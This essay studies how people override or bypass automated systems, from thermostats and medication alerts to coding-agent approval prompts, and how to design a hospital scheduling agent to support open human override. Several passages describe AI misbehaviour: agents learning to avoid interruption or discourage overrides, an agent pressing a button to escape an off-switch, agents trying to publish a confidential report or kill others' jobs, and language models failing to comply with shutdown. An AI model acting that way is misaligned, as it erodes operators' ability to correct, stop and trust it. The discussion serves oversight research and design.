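The controller still should not treat 72°F as the person's permanent preference. In the home survey described earlier, nearly half of the answers included a reason besides being too hot or cold. A short comment explaining the override would make the record more useful. The controller's score also should not penalize every override, because a learning system might then learn to prevent people from overriding it.

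Reading back the setpoint also cannot detect a bypass outside the software. If someone warms a sensor with a desk lamp, the setpoint still matches the command, and the system records the false reading as a real temperature. This does more harm with a learning controller than with an ordinary one, because a learning controller also learns from the false data. That is another reason to give people an override that the software records.

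### Gradual introduction in 44 buildings

Berkeley Lab's 2026 account covers 44 buildings in the United States, Canada and Australia. The conditions were closer to ordinary use because 12 software providers did the work with their own products. Most of the methods followed explicit rules and did not learn, but they also let outside software change a building's settings. About 60% of the methods adjusted setpoints continuously, 32% made single corrections, such as releasing a forgotten override, and the rest ran short tests of the equipment.

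Granderson and colleagues advise owners to start slowly with the operating staff, explain how each method works and show a clear recommendation before the software acts. The owner should also decide in advance who may authorize a change. These steps give operators a chance to object when they know most about the effect on their building.

Having an operator approve each change works well for a single correction but not for continuous control. Software that updates a setpoint every five minutes, the most common interval in these buildings, makes 288 decisions a day. An operator asked to review them all would soon approve them without looking. The operator can instead approve the limits within which the software may act, or review one plan a day, as in QCoefficient's service.

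For continuous control, Granderson and colleagues also recommend the heartbeat signal described earlier. If the signal is lost, control returns to the building's own sequences. This works only if staff maintain those sequences, including any changes they have made since the outside software took over.

A heartbeat shows only that the software is connected. During the Berkeley wildfire, the controller could have kept sending signals on time while planning to use air that the closed dampers kept out. People therefore still need a way to stop software that is running normally but making bad decisions. A learning controller also has to record when the fallback was in control, or it will attribute the results to commands that never took effect.

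Some of the software also ignores certain requests on purpose. In one method, each room that needs more air sends a request, and the fan pressure rises when

*R* − *I* > 0

where *R* is the number of requests and *I* is the number the software ignores. Ignoring a room with a leaking valve or an extremely low setpoint prevents it from driving up the fan speed for everyone. But a room that keeps asking for air may also be a room full of uncomfortable people. If the software ignores it without telling the operator, the occupants lose the one objection the system could register, and they may block a vent or bring in a fan instead. The operator should see a list of ignored rooms and investigate each one.

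Granderson and colleagues report that the methods worked reliably and safely and that operating staff were receptive. The paper illustrates this with ten successful tests but gives no measured energy savings, because most of the tests lasted only hours or days. It also doesn't report how many recommendations operators refused or how often they later overrode the software. Software that asks for authorization can record each refusal with little extra effort. If providers published those numbers with the reasons, a building owner could see whether operators had accepted the product or just hadn't had time to object yet.

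## How people bypass AI tools and the checks placed on them

Hospitals, a retailer, a child-welfare hotline and an AI company have recorded how often people reject what a computer proposes, which the building trials mostly did not. Sometimes staff ignore a tool or work around it, as when a doctor dismisses a warning about a prescription. In other cases, people keep using an AI but drop the checks on it. For example, a programmer may use a coding agent, which is an AI that writes and runs software, and set it up to ask for permission before it runs a command. The programmer can then turn off these requests or approve every command without reading it.

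The doctor's action gives the computer less control, while the programmer's gives it more. Most of the building overrides described so far resemble the doctor's. The programmer is more like an operator who has to authorize 288 setpoint changes a day and stops reading them.

### Medication alerts

When a doctor orders a drug, hospital software checks it against the patient's record and may halt the order with a warning. Many of these warnings come from fixed rules rather than AI, but they are a useful precedent for AI tools because the software logs how clinicians respond.

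*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of alerts warning that two drugs may be harmful together. Clinicians overrode 79.8% of these alerts in the pooled results, and between 55.4% and 95.7% in individual studies. The share of overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. If clinicians at a hospital override 80 of every 100 alerts, about three of those overrides could be inappropriate, or more than 70, so the override rate alone is a poor measure of safety.

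Some of that range probably comes from reviewers applying different standards. An older study found that about one in five overrides of alerts for drugs outside a hospital's approved list was inappropriate, according to AHRQ PSNet's *The frequency of inappropriate nonformulary medication alert overrides in the inpatient setting* (2017). Only five of the 44 studies measured what happened to patients. Another review, *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, describes the benefit to patients as unproven.

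A very high override rate can be partly justified. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined all 101,492 drug allergy alerts that prescribers at an Alabama hospital received in 2023. The prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. Only 9.7% of the alerts concerned the exact drug in the patient's allergy record, and the rest concerned a related one. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug, usually after the allergy was on record. The researchers estimate that the hospital could safely suppress 52% to 70% of the alerts.

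But the prescribers don't seem to have been picking out the false alarms. They overrode almost the same share of alerts when the patient had no record of receiving the drug, and they overrode 98.5% of alerts even when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening.

By contrast, clinicians accepted 1,479 of the 2,361 alerts studied in *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*. The alerts concerned patients whose genes affect how they process certain painkillers. The acceptance rate stayed between 60% and 66% each year from 2020 to 2024. Subtracting the patients who had used such painkillers before from the totals shows that the rate differed greatly between them and the other patients.

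| Type of alert | Overridden when the record shows earlier use | Overridden when it shows none |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy, Alabama hospital | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| Genetic risk with certain painkillers | 60% | 4% |

The clinicians who received the genetic alerts appear to have read them and considered the patient's history. The comparison isn't controlled, because the drugs, risks and clinicians differed. The genetic alerts were also much rarer, about 470 a year, which may be why clinicians still read them. In Alabama, physicians told the researchers informally that false alerts were so frequent that they often anticipated them and picked a meaningless reason, such as the default. The earlier false-alarm calculation would predict this.

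An alert can also be accurate but irrelevant. In the hospital described in *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, most alerts were appropriate in content, but many weren't relevant to the particular patient. Other alerts malfunction. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists one, meant for hospital admissions, that appears by accident when an outpatient clinician opens the record. Clinicians are right to dismiss that alert every time, but doing so doesn't fix the malfunction.

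The reasons people enter rarely help anyone find such faults. In Alabama, the most common reason was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", given for 42.8% of overrides. Prescribers chose "Allergy information not correct" for fewer than 1%, even though so many patients had taken the drug before. If nobody corrects the allergy record, the same alert will return with the next order. At the pharmacy studied in *Evaluation of Overridden Drug Utilization Review (DUR) Alerts*, staff explained their decision in writing for only 1.2% of the drug interaction alerts they overrode. This suggests that operators might rarely use a comment field added to building overrides.

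Hospitals can get more compliance by making alerts harder to pass. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that one hospital's mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, while its warnings stopped 54.2% and its reminders stopped 1%. But the hospital used these alert levels for different kinds of problems, and some of the prescriptions the software stopped may have been appropriate. Making all of Alabama's allergy alerts mandatory would have blocked many drugs that patients had already taken.

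### Orders at an auto-parts retailer

A shop can judge overrides by their effect on profit, which avoids some of the disagreement about which overrides are appropriate. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) studied a retailer of replacement car parts whose merchants could override an automated ordering tool. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

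However, overrides raised profitability for products in their growth stage, while lowering it for mature and declining ones. According to the study's abstract, firms allow overrides because managers may have information the tool lacks. This is most likely for newer products, which have little sales history for the tool to use. A retailer that banned all overrides because of the 5.77% average would also lose the profitable ones.

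A later experiment changed what the merchants could override. In Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, merchants at a spare-parts chain could adjust the demand forecast that went into the inventory algorithm, which then worked out the rest. Profitability rose by 4.92% on average compared with automation alone. The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants, according to its web appendix. Only 521 of the products (3%) were in their growth stage, so those products probably don't explain the whole gain.

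The two results come from separate experiments, so one can't be subtracted from the other. Together they suggest that people may be better at telling an algorithm what it doesn't know than at replacing its answer. A building operator, for example, could tell the control system that forty people will use a meeting room at eleven, instead of locking the supply air at 52°F. The later experiment also supports the finding that more accurate forecasts don't always bring more profit, so a company that judged its merchants only by forecast accuracy could misjudge their adjustments.

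### Child-welfare screeners and wrong risk scores

Staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that predicts risk from government records and shows a score from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's risk of removal from home reached 18, the tool labeled the case a mandatory investigation. A worker then needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

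Workers had sometimes seen the wrong score because a technical fault, discovered later, gave the tool some wrong inputs, including false zeros. The fault let De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, study a situation that would be unethical to create on purpose. They analyzed 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool was introduced, comparing the score shown with the score the tool should have shown.

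The workers did pay attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of all cases both before and after it arrived, but their rate for cases that deserved a mandatory label rose from 58% to 71%. They also often disagreed with the tool, even though rejecting a mandatory label required a supervisor's approval. They investigated 66% of all cases shown with that label and 57% of those shown with it by mistake, which means they rejected 43% of the mistaken labels.

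Following the other 57% wasn't always an error, because the score is only one reason to investigate. A wrong label means the tool's inputs were wrong, but the family may still have needed help.

Workers were better at noticing when a score was too low than when it was too high. Among cases shown with a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. The investigations supported their judgment, as caseworkers opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families they visited in that range, compared with 15% of the others. When scores were too high, the workers' corrections were clear only in the top range. They may have worried more about missing a child in danger than about making an unnecessary visit.

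De-Arteaga and colleagues think two conditions helped the workers. They could still hear the call and open the county's records, which held the correct information. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed, and the researchers couldn't tell whether people hired later would do as well. A building operator with a thermometer has a similar advantage over one who can see only the faulty sensor's reading.

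The workers corrected many individual cases without discovering the fault. The screen showed a score but none of the inputs, and the researchers think workers might have noticed the false zeros if they had seen the inputs. The workers' corrections left the cause in place, as an operator's workaround for a bad sensor does.

### Approval requests from coding agents

The best public figures on checks for AI agents come from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. By default, Claude Code used to need a person's approval before it ran commands or changed files. In August 2026, for users on individual and team plans, Anthropic began replacing this approval step with an automated check. The figures helped Anthropic argue for the change, so the company had an interest in showing that human review worked badly.

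Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and described approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks off. In June 2026, about half of active command-line users had given the agent a standing permission, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Nearly all of these permissions were broad enough to allow almost any command.

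A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people were careless. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, someone who reads every request with perfect judgment will approve 99.9% of them. The rejection rate for plans is more telling, since users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them before it started work. Approving a plan is a single decision about something the user cares about, and people evidently read the plans. But many of those rejections may have been because the user wanted a different approach, not because of safety concerns.

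Anthropic also tested attention by hiring 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Once in each session, the text of an approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would never actually run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). People missed 800 commands that the check caught, the check missed six that a person caught, and both missed 110.

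Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is a likely explanation, but people who approve quickly may also get through more requests, so some of the decline could be because they made up more of the testers who reached 50. Testers may also have been less careful than they would be at work, because a mistake in the test environment would not have damaged their own projects.

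Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. The sessions were not a random sample, and users had chosen their own settings, so the difference may partly reflect who used each setting and what they used it for.

### When a check interrupts too often

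An approval request for a harmless command is like an occupancy sensor that turns the lights out on someone at work. The person loses time immediately and can see why, but sees the benefit of the check only if something goes wrong. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories from Anthropic, describes review as a bottleneck when sessions last for hours or several run at the same time. Anthropic says fatigue from the requests was pushing engineers at the payroll company Gusto toward skipping the checks entirely. The independent developer Simon Willison agrees that "confirmation fatigue is real".

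An invented example shows why people stop reading requests. Suppose each request takes ten seconds to read, one command in 10,000 is dangerous, and a dangerous command destroys 100 hours of work. Approving everything unread then loses an average of 36 seconds per command.

| Who reads the request | Time spent per command | Average loss prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who catches every dangerous command | 10 seconds | 36 seconds |
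| Someone who catches 13.6%, like the average tester | 10 seconds | 4.9 seconds |
| Someone who catches 5%, like testers after 50 requests | 10 seconds | 1.8 seconds |

In this example, reading the requests is worth the time only for someone who catches more than about 28% of the dangerous commands. The check would be valuable if people stayed attentive, but the number of requests makes that difficult. A tired user who stops reading may be using their time sensibly, even though the risk remains.

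The calculation also depends on who suffers the loss. If nine tenths of the damage would fall on colleagues, even a perfect reader spends ten seconds to save only 3.6 seconds of their own time. That user has the same incentive as a building operator who hears the complaints but never sees the energy bill.

The sensor analogy is limited because a sensor that turns the lights off on someone has failed to detect them, while a check that requests approval for a harmless command is usually working as its designers intended. Repairing the sensor may solve the first problem, but designers can only prevent unnecessary approval requests by changing which commands require approval.

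Approvals given without reading are also harder to detect than a taped sensor. The software can record when a user turns approval requests off, but if the user approves every command without looking, the log looks the same as it would under careful supervision. The closest building equivalent is a sensor that someone has warmed with a lamp, since the system records the false temperature as if it were real.

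### How supervision changes with experience

People give coding agents more freedom as they use them more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those who had reached 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with about ten sessions stopped it in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work after a user's instruction), and more experienced people stopped it in about 9%. Anthropic concludes that users move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. Many building operators supervise a controller this way, and it could be a better use of attention than reading every command.

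The figures could have other explanations. People who use a coding agent 750 times probably liked it from the start, so part of the increase may come from less trusting users giving up early. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. And because manual approval was the default, some of the change may come from people discovering a setting they would have preferred on the first day.

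More interruptions don't necessarily mean closer attention to safety. In 32% of the interruptions studied, users supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also stopped it because they had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves. None of the five most common reasons was specifically about preventing harm, though some of the corrections may have prevented some. An interruption can also come too late, after the agent has acted.

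On Anthropic's public programming interface, which businesses use to build their own agents, a person appeared to have some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic's model classified the actions and tended to label them as having human involvement when there was none, so the true figures may be lower. Long tasks have too many steps for anyone to approve each one, and mistakes in them may also be the hardest to notice.

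### Where the comparison with buildings breaks down

The building studies mostly concern people who trust automation too little or have good reason not to trust it. With AI, trusting it too much is at least as serious an error as trusting it too little. According to studies that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, complex tasks and time pressure may make excessive trust more likely. Both conditions are common when an agent works quickly on something its user doesn't fully understand.

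Whether a bypass is justified depends partly on how much harm it does if it turns out to be a mistake. In the earlier building example, an operator was right to override a controller when the chance of a fault was only 9%, because a needless override did little harm. The same reasoning supports stopping an AI agent on a slight suspicion, since the work can usually resume later. It doesn't support removing the checks on the agent, which saves a person a few seconds at a time but risks a much larger loss.

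Agents can also affect more than most building controls do. A blocked vent can raise the fan speed for a whole floor, but the effect ends at the ductwork. Anthropic describes three agent actions that its automated check stopped inside the company. In one, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public site. In another, an agent tried to stop programs across about two thousand groups of processes and had queued deletions that would have ended other training jobs. The user who approves such a command may not know what else it would affect, and the people whose work it would destroy never see the request.

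Some of these harms are also permanent. When an operator releases an override, the room usually returns to normal within hours, although a frozen coil can burst. A company can't take back a confidential report once others have copied it. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the nearly one million agent actions it sampled were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes a thousand actions a day would take about eight irreversible ones. Ending a forgotten fan override after a week instead of six months removes most of the waste. Ending an agent's standing permission early is less reassuring, because the agent can do all the damage in the first minute.

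Several findings from buildings apply here despite these differences. The best supported is that counting overrides or approvals doesn't show whether people made good decisions. This is as true of medication alerts and coding agents as of thermostats. To judge those decisions, the owner of an AI tool, like the owner of a building, has to look at individual cases or test people's attention directly.

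People also override better when they can check the facts themselves, as the child-welfare workers could. Programmers can often run an agent's code to see whether it works, which Anthropic gives as a reason software is unusually easy to supervise. A lawyer or doctor may need as much expertise to check an agent's answer as to produce it, so the pattern seen among experienced programmers may not hold in law or medicine.

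People's objections to AI also contain information, as occupants' comments about stuck dampers did. The merchants' changes to the forecast improved profits, and about a third of people's interruptions gave the coding agent facts or corrections it lacked. The evidence that people bypass checks because the checks interrupt them too often is weaker. That explanation fits the falling refusal rate and the users' own accounts, but none of these studies randomly reduced the number of requests and measured whether people then stopped bypassing the checks.

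The finding that an easy, visible off switch is better than a hidden bypass transfers least well from buildings to AI. It holds for stopping an agent. Visibility also helps when people turn off the checks on an agent, but making those checks easy to turn off can be dangerous because they may protect people other than the user. A programmer who turns off approvals on a shared system removes a protection from colleagues who were never asked, whereas an office worker who switches off automatic blinds mainly affects their own room.

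## How to design an AI agent so that people override it openly

In this invented example, a hospital uses an AI agent to schedule maintenance. Every night the agent assigns the next day's jobs, such as filter changes, pump repairs and generator tests, to 14 technicians, and during the day it moves jobs when something breaks. The technicians can change assignments in the system but rarely do. They follow their own plan in a shared spreadsheet that their managers don't know about, and record that each job was done at the time the agent had planned.

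### How the hospital finds the spreadsheet

The agent's records show almost every job finished on time. But the building automation system also records when many of the machines stop, and some jobs require a stop. For example, a technician has to stop an air handler's fan to change its filters. An engineer in the facilities department takes 120 such jobs from March and looks up when each machine stopped.

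| When the machine stopped | Jobs |
|---|---|
| Within an hour of the planned time | 66 |
| At another time on the same day | 31 |
| On a different day | 17 |
| No stop in the data | 6 |

So 54 of the 120 jobs (45%) did not go as planned, yet the technicians had recorded only four changes.

That gap alone doesn't prove a bypass, because technicians run late, emergencies interrupt them, and a missing stop may mean only that the data are incomplete. But of the 48 jobs done at another time, 36 were for the operating rooms, and 29 of those took place between 5 and 7 p.m. Ordinary delays would be scattered across the day and the building, so somebody is probably planning these jobs for the early evening.

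After the head of the department promises not to punish anyone for the answer, the engineer shows the technicians the pattern and asks what the agent gets wrong about the operating rooms. They bring out the spreadsheet. If the engineer had instead demanded to know who was ignoring the schedule, the technicians would have had good reason to deny it.

The agent puts filter changes into gaps in the surgery calendar, but operations overrun and nurses use the gaps for cleaning. The technicians phone the charge nurse, who runs the operating rooms that day and knows when one will be free. To enter the agreed time in the system, they had to fill in a form with eleven fields, which took four minutes. The agent still had only the calendar to go by, so it often moved the job back overnight. Managers also received a monthly list that ranked technicians by how many changes they had made.

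The hospital lets the charge nurse mark when a room is free, stops the agent from moving a job that a person has placed, replaces the form and drops the ranking. Training the technicians to use the form would not fix the problems these changes address. The hospital could introduce the nurses' updates in four of its eight operating rooms and repeat the comparison a month later. If the updates help, the gap between planned and actual times should shrink more in those four rooms than in the others.

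### The design, step by step

The same reasoning leads to a design for the whole system, though the evidence for its parts is uneven.

| Step | At the hospital | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| An override quicker than the workaround | Drag the job to another time | Analogy for the speed; experiments for giving people partial control |
| A short reason | One tap or a few words, never compulsory | Field evidence |
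| An expiry or review date | A standing rule comes up for review after 30 days | Field tests of releasing overrides; interviews about forgotten ones |
| A safe fallback | The last plan that a person approved | Field use in buildings, without a comparison |
| A person who answers objections | A named planner replies within two working days | Interviews and analogy |
| Approval checks only for consequential actions | The agent asks before it cuts off water to a ward | Experiment for the problem; analogy for the remedy |

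The technicians move about 12 jobs a day, which would take 48 minutes with the old form. The spreadsheet takes half a minute per job, plus ten minutes a day to compare it with the agent's plan, for a total of 16 minutes. An official override is therefore quicker than the spreadsheet if it takes less than 80 seconds per job. Dragging a job across the screen might take 15 seconds, but the saving disappears if the agent moves the job back and the technician has to start again.

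Some overrides should require a second person's agreement, even though that makes them slower. Postponing a generator test past its required date, for example, removes a protection from patients who know nothing about it, whereas postponing a filter change by a few hours does little harm. The technician should still be able to request the test delay as easily as the filter delay.

Letting people correct the information the agent plans from also helps. If the charge nurse enters that room 4 is in use until three, the agent can replan every job in that room, whereas moving one filter change fixes only that job. The retailer's merchants raised profits when they could adjust the forecast behind an algorithm, and people in the forecasting experiments used a model more when they could adjust its answers. None of these experiments measured whether people use hidden workarounds less when they have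 a quick override.

Collecting people's reasons for overrides has had mixed results. Comments from occupants of the Genie building helped its manager find real faults, but prescribers in Alabama often picked a meaningless reason to get past an alert. The hospital could offer a few reasons that the technicians write themselves, such as "room in use" or "part not here", with none selected in advance. A technician in a hurry should be able to leave the reason blank, because a blank is less misleading than a false reason.

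Most of these overrides need no expiry date, because moving a job stops mattering once the job is done. But a rule such as "never stop pump 3 on dialysis days" can outlive its purpose, like a forgotten setpoint, so it should have a review date. After that date, the rule should stay in force until somebody decides whether to keep it, because patients may still depend on it.

A fallback is harder to design for an agent than for a fan, because the agent makes arrangements with people. Suppose it has told a ward that the water will be off from ten o'clock and has sent a plumber, and someone stops the agent at five to ten. The nurses still expect the water to go off, and the plumber may not know whether to continue. So the agent has to keep an up-to-date list of unfinished arrangements that a person can take over. A building can return to its own control sequences when a heartbeat signal fails,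 but the hospital's fallback depends on staff who can still plan a day's work. They could practice by planning the work without the agent one morning a month.

The planner who answers objections needs the authority to change the agent's settings and enough time to handle the objections. Twenty a week at 15 minutes each would take five hours. The planner can reject an objection if they explain why. Toronto's arena staff and the California operators described having nobody to turn to. Their accounts make it plausible that appointing someone would reduce bypassing, but they don't show that it does.

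An agent that makes 150 changes in an eight-hour day would interrupt somebody about every three minutes if each one needed approval. The hospital could require approval only for actions that are hard to undo or that affect people who can't see the request, such as cutting off power or medical gas. Perhaps four a day would qualify. Each request should go to someone who knows the consequences, so a ward's charge nurse should approve a water shutdown there. Staff also need a way to add other actions that require approval, because a routine filter change can be serious if the patient in the room has a weakened immune system.

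The low and falling refusal rate among Anthropic's testers supports asking less often, though their study didn't test that remedy.

### Why a low override rate is a bad target

The hospital might be tempted to penalize the agent for every override, on the theory that a good schedule needs few corrections. Leaving aside overrides of good assignments, the number of overrides in a week is

*B* · *n* · *r*

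where *B* is the number of bad assignments, *n* is the share of them that staff notice and *r* is the share of those that staff override openly. The agent can halve the total in very different ways:

| What changes | Bad assignments | Noticed | Overridden openly | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 40 | 75% | 80% | 24 |
| The agent plans better | 20 | 75% | 80% | 12 |
| Overriding takes longer | 40 | 75% | 40% | 12 |
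| The screen no longer shows clashes with surgery | 40 | 37.5% | 80% | 12 |

All three changes give the agent the same score, but only better planning helps the hospital. If overriding takes longer, staff notice 30 bad assignments but put up with 18 of them or deal with them in the spreadsheet. If the screen hides the clashes, 25 bad assignments go unnoticed.

An agent can learn to discourage overrides without setting out to deceive anyone. If it tries different ways of presenting the plan and keeps those that lead to fewer overrides, it can end up with shorter explanations because they give people less to object to. It could also learn to schedule disputed jobs for the night shift, when few people are around, or to assign them to new technicians, who rarely argue.

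Rewarding a high override rate would be no better, because the agent could earn points by making assignments that people are bound to change. The hospital should score it on results such as breakdowns, delayed operations and required tests completed on time. A technician and a nurse could also judge 20 randomly chosen assignments each month, whether or not anyone had objected to them. Their reviews would catch some bad assignments that nobody had noticed, but would give only a rough estimate of how common bad assignments are. If a fifth of all assignments were bad, a sample of 20 would usually contain between one and seven bad ones, so the hospital would need several months of samples to detect an improvement.

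### Learning without an incentive to avoid interruption

Leaving overrides out of the score may not be enough. If the agent earns points for finished jobs, it still loses the points for any job that people stop it from finishing. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies how to interrupt a reinforcement learning agent without teaching it that interruptions are bad.

In their example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts down the robot if it is outside and carries it in, so it gets no reward. If we ignore the time it takes to go out, carrying boxes is worth 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its designers consider the outdoor job more important.

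Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's own choice, and not as part of the task. They call an agent safely interruptible if, even after many interruptions, it learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. Whether an agent does so depends on how it learns. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, keep an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step they move the estimate toward a target:

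Q-learning: *r* + *γ* · max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Sarsa: *r* + *γ* · *Q*(*s*′, *a*ₙₑₓₜ)

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new situation, and *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning uses the best action available in the new situation, whatever the agent does next, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes. If a person forces the agent to stop, Sarsa uses the stop as the next action, so it learns that situations in which people step in have low value.

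In a calculation from the paper, *γ* is 0.5. One course of action is never interrupted and earns 0.9 at every step, so it is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8 in total. Without interruptions, another would earn 1 at every step and be worth 2, but it passes through a situation where people can force the agent into an action that earns nothing. If they do so at least half the time, the second course is worth at most 1.75. An agent that takes the interruptions into account therefore chooses the first course and never goes where people can interrupt it.

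Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. They fix Sarsa by making it learn from the action it would have chosen without the interruption. They also prove a weaker version of the result for an idealized agent that can learn in a much wider range of environments but that no real computer could run.

The proof for Q-learning assumes that the designers have given the agent the right reward function and that the number of situations is finite. The agent must also be able to get from any situation to any other, and must try every action in every situation infinitely often. Even then, the effect of interruptions disappears only in the long run. A hospital can't meet these conditions, because an agent must not close an oxygen valve to find out what happens, and some mistakes are permanent.

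A further condition is stranger. If people always interrupted the agent in the same situation, it would never find out where its own choice would have led. The proof therefore allows a press of the stop button to have no effect some of the time. In one version, the chance that a press works is

1 − *c*/√*n*

where *n* is the number of times the agent has been in that situation and *c* is a constant of at most 1. If *c* is 1, one press in ten fails on the hundredth visit and one in a hundred on the ten-thousandth. A smaller *c* makes failures rarer but also makes the agent explore less. The hospital needs a button that works every time, so the agent would have to do this exploring in a simulation.

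Orseau and Armstrong left open whether every learning method can easily be made safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, classes both policy-gradient methods and Sarsa as not safely interruptible, though a simple modification sometimes fixes this. Developers often use policy-gradient methods to train agents based on language models, so the finding that Q-learning is safely interruptible doesn't automatically apply to those agents.

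*Parenting* (2019) reports an off-switch experiment in which an agent has to cross a grid. On one square, the agent has a 50% chance of being interrupted, which freezes it there for good. Pressing a button removes that square. An agent rewarded only for speed learns to press the button. Another agent, trained with 50 requests for feedback on its behavior, did not learn to press it in any of 100 trials. The researchers had expected this because the person giving feedback would never favor a clip of the agent avoiding an interruption. At the hospital, a supervisor whose own rating depended on a low override count might favor such a clip.

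The hospital should also test the stop function on the agent it buys. According to ScienceAlert, some of the 13 language models that researchers tested in 2025 did not comply with a shutdown.

A safely interruptible agent plans as though nobody will interrupt it again, so it will put tomorrow's filter change back at one o'clock, however often the technicians have moved it. It has no incentive to resist them, but it has learned nothing from them either. Deleting the interrupted periods from its training data would not solve this, and Orseau and Armstrong warn that doing so can introduce bias. The agent needs to receive the objection as a fact about the hospital, such as "room 4 is in use until three". That fact changes the agent's plan without changing its score.

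### Recording overrides without watching staff

To learn from an override, the hospital has to record what the agent planned, what the person did instead, and when and why. The record also needs the person's name, so that the next shift can ask them whether the reason still holds. But managers can use the same record to rank technicians, as the monthly list did, and technicians who expect this may go back to the spreadsheet.

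If managers then track the technicians' phones to catch them, the result could be worse than a spreadsheet, because technicians might start doing each job at the planned time even when the operating room isn't ready. Planned and actual times would then match, and the hospital would lose its best evidence that the schedule is bad. This is an inference from what building operators said about their low standing with managers and from the popularity of the office tower's anonymous suggestions, not a measured effect.

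The hospital also has a good reason to keep names, because it has to be able to find out what happened if a careless override leaves a ward without hot water. It could show names to the maintenance team while an override is in force, then store them separately for 90 days and open them only to investigate an incident. Outside an investigation, managers would see only totals by type of job and part of the building. Even totals can identify someone if, for example, only one electrician works at night, so the managers' report should leave out very small groups.

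Comparing planned and actual times is a way of monitoring staff, so the hospital should tell the technicians about it, take the data from machines rather than people's phones, and use the results to look for bad assignments. The hospital can record the agent's plans and commands in much more detail. But a complete log of the agent would also include the messages technicians wrote to it, so the limits on names should cover those messages too.

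### What current rules would require

As adopted in 2024, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing an AI system the Act classes as high-risk be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state.

These duties don't apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amends the Act, came into force on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It delayed the part of the Act that contains Article 14 until December 2, 2027, for systems that are high-risk because of how they are used, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. For safety components built into regulated products, the date is August 2, 2028, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*.

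The hospital's agent may be high-risk. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists critical infrastructure and employment among the high-risk areas. The Act's employment category covers systems that allocate tasks based on workers' behavior or personal traits, or that monitor and evaluate their performance. An agent that assigns jobs only by location and due date might fall outside this category, but it would probably be covered if it favored whoever worked fastest last month or ranked technicians by their overrides.

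Article 14 covers the override, the stop and the safe fallback. It doesn't mention reasons, review dates or a person who answers objections. The old eleven-field form let technicians reverse the agent's output, so the hospital might argue that it complied. A regulator could reply that the Article also requires oversight to be effective, and that a form nobody uses doesn't meet that requirement.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published on September 14, 2026, for a six-week consultation, covers how the model itself should behave. According to *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026), models must never resist interruption, override, correction or shutdown, and must not hide what they have done from human auditors. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that any other AI system a model delegates work to must also honor shutdown instructions.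 If the hospital's agent had delegated ordering parts to a second agent, stopping the work would have to stop the orders too.

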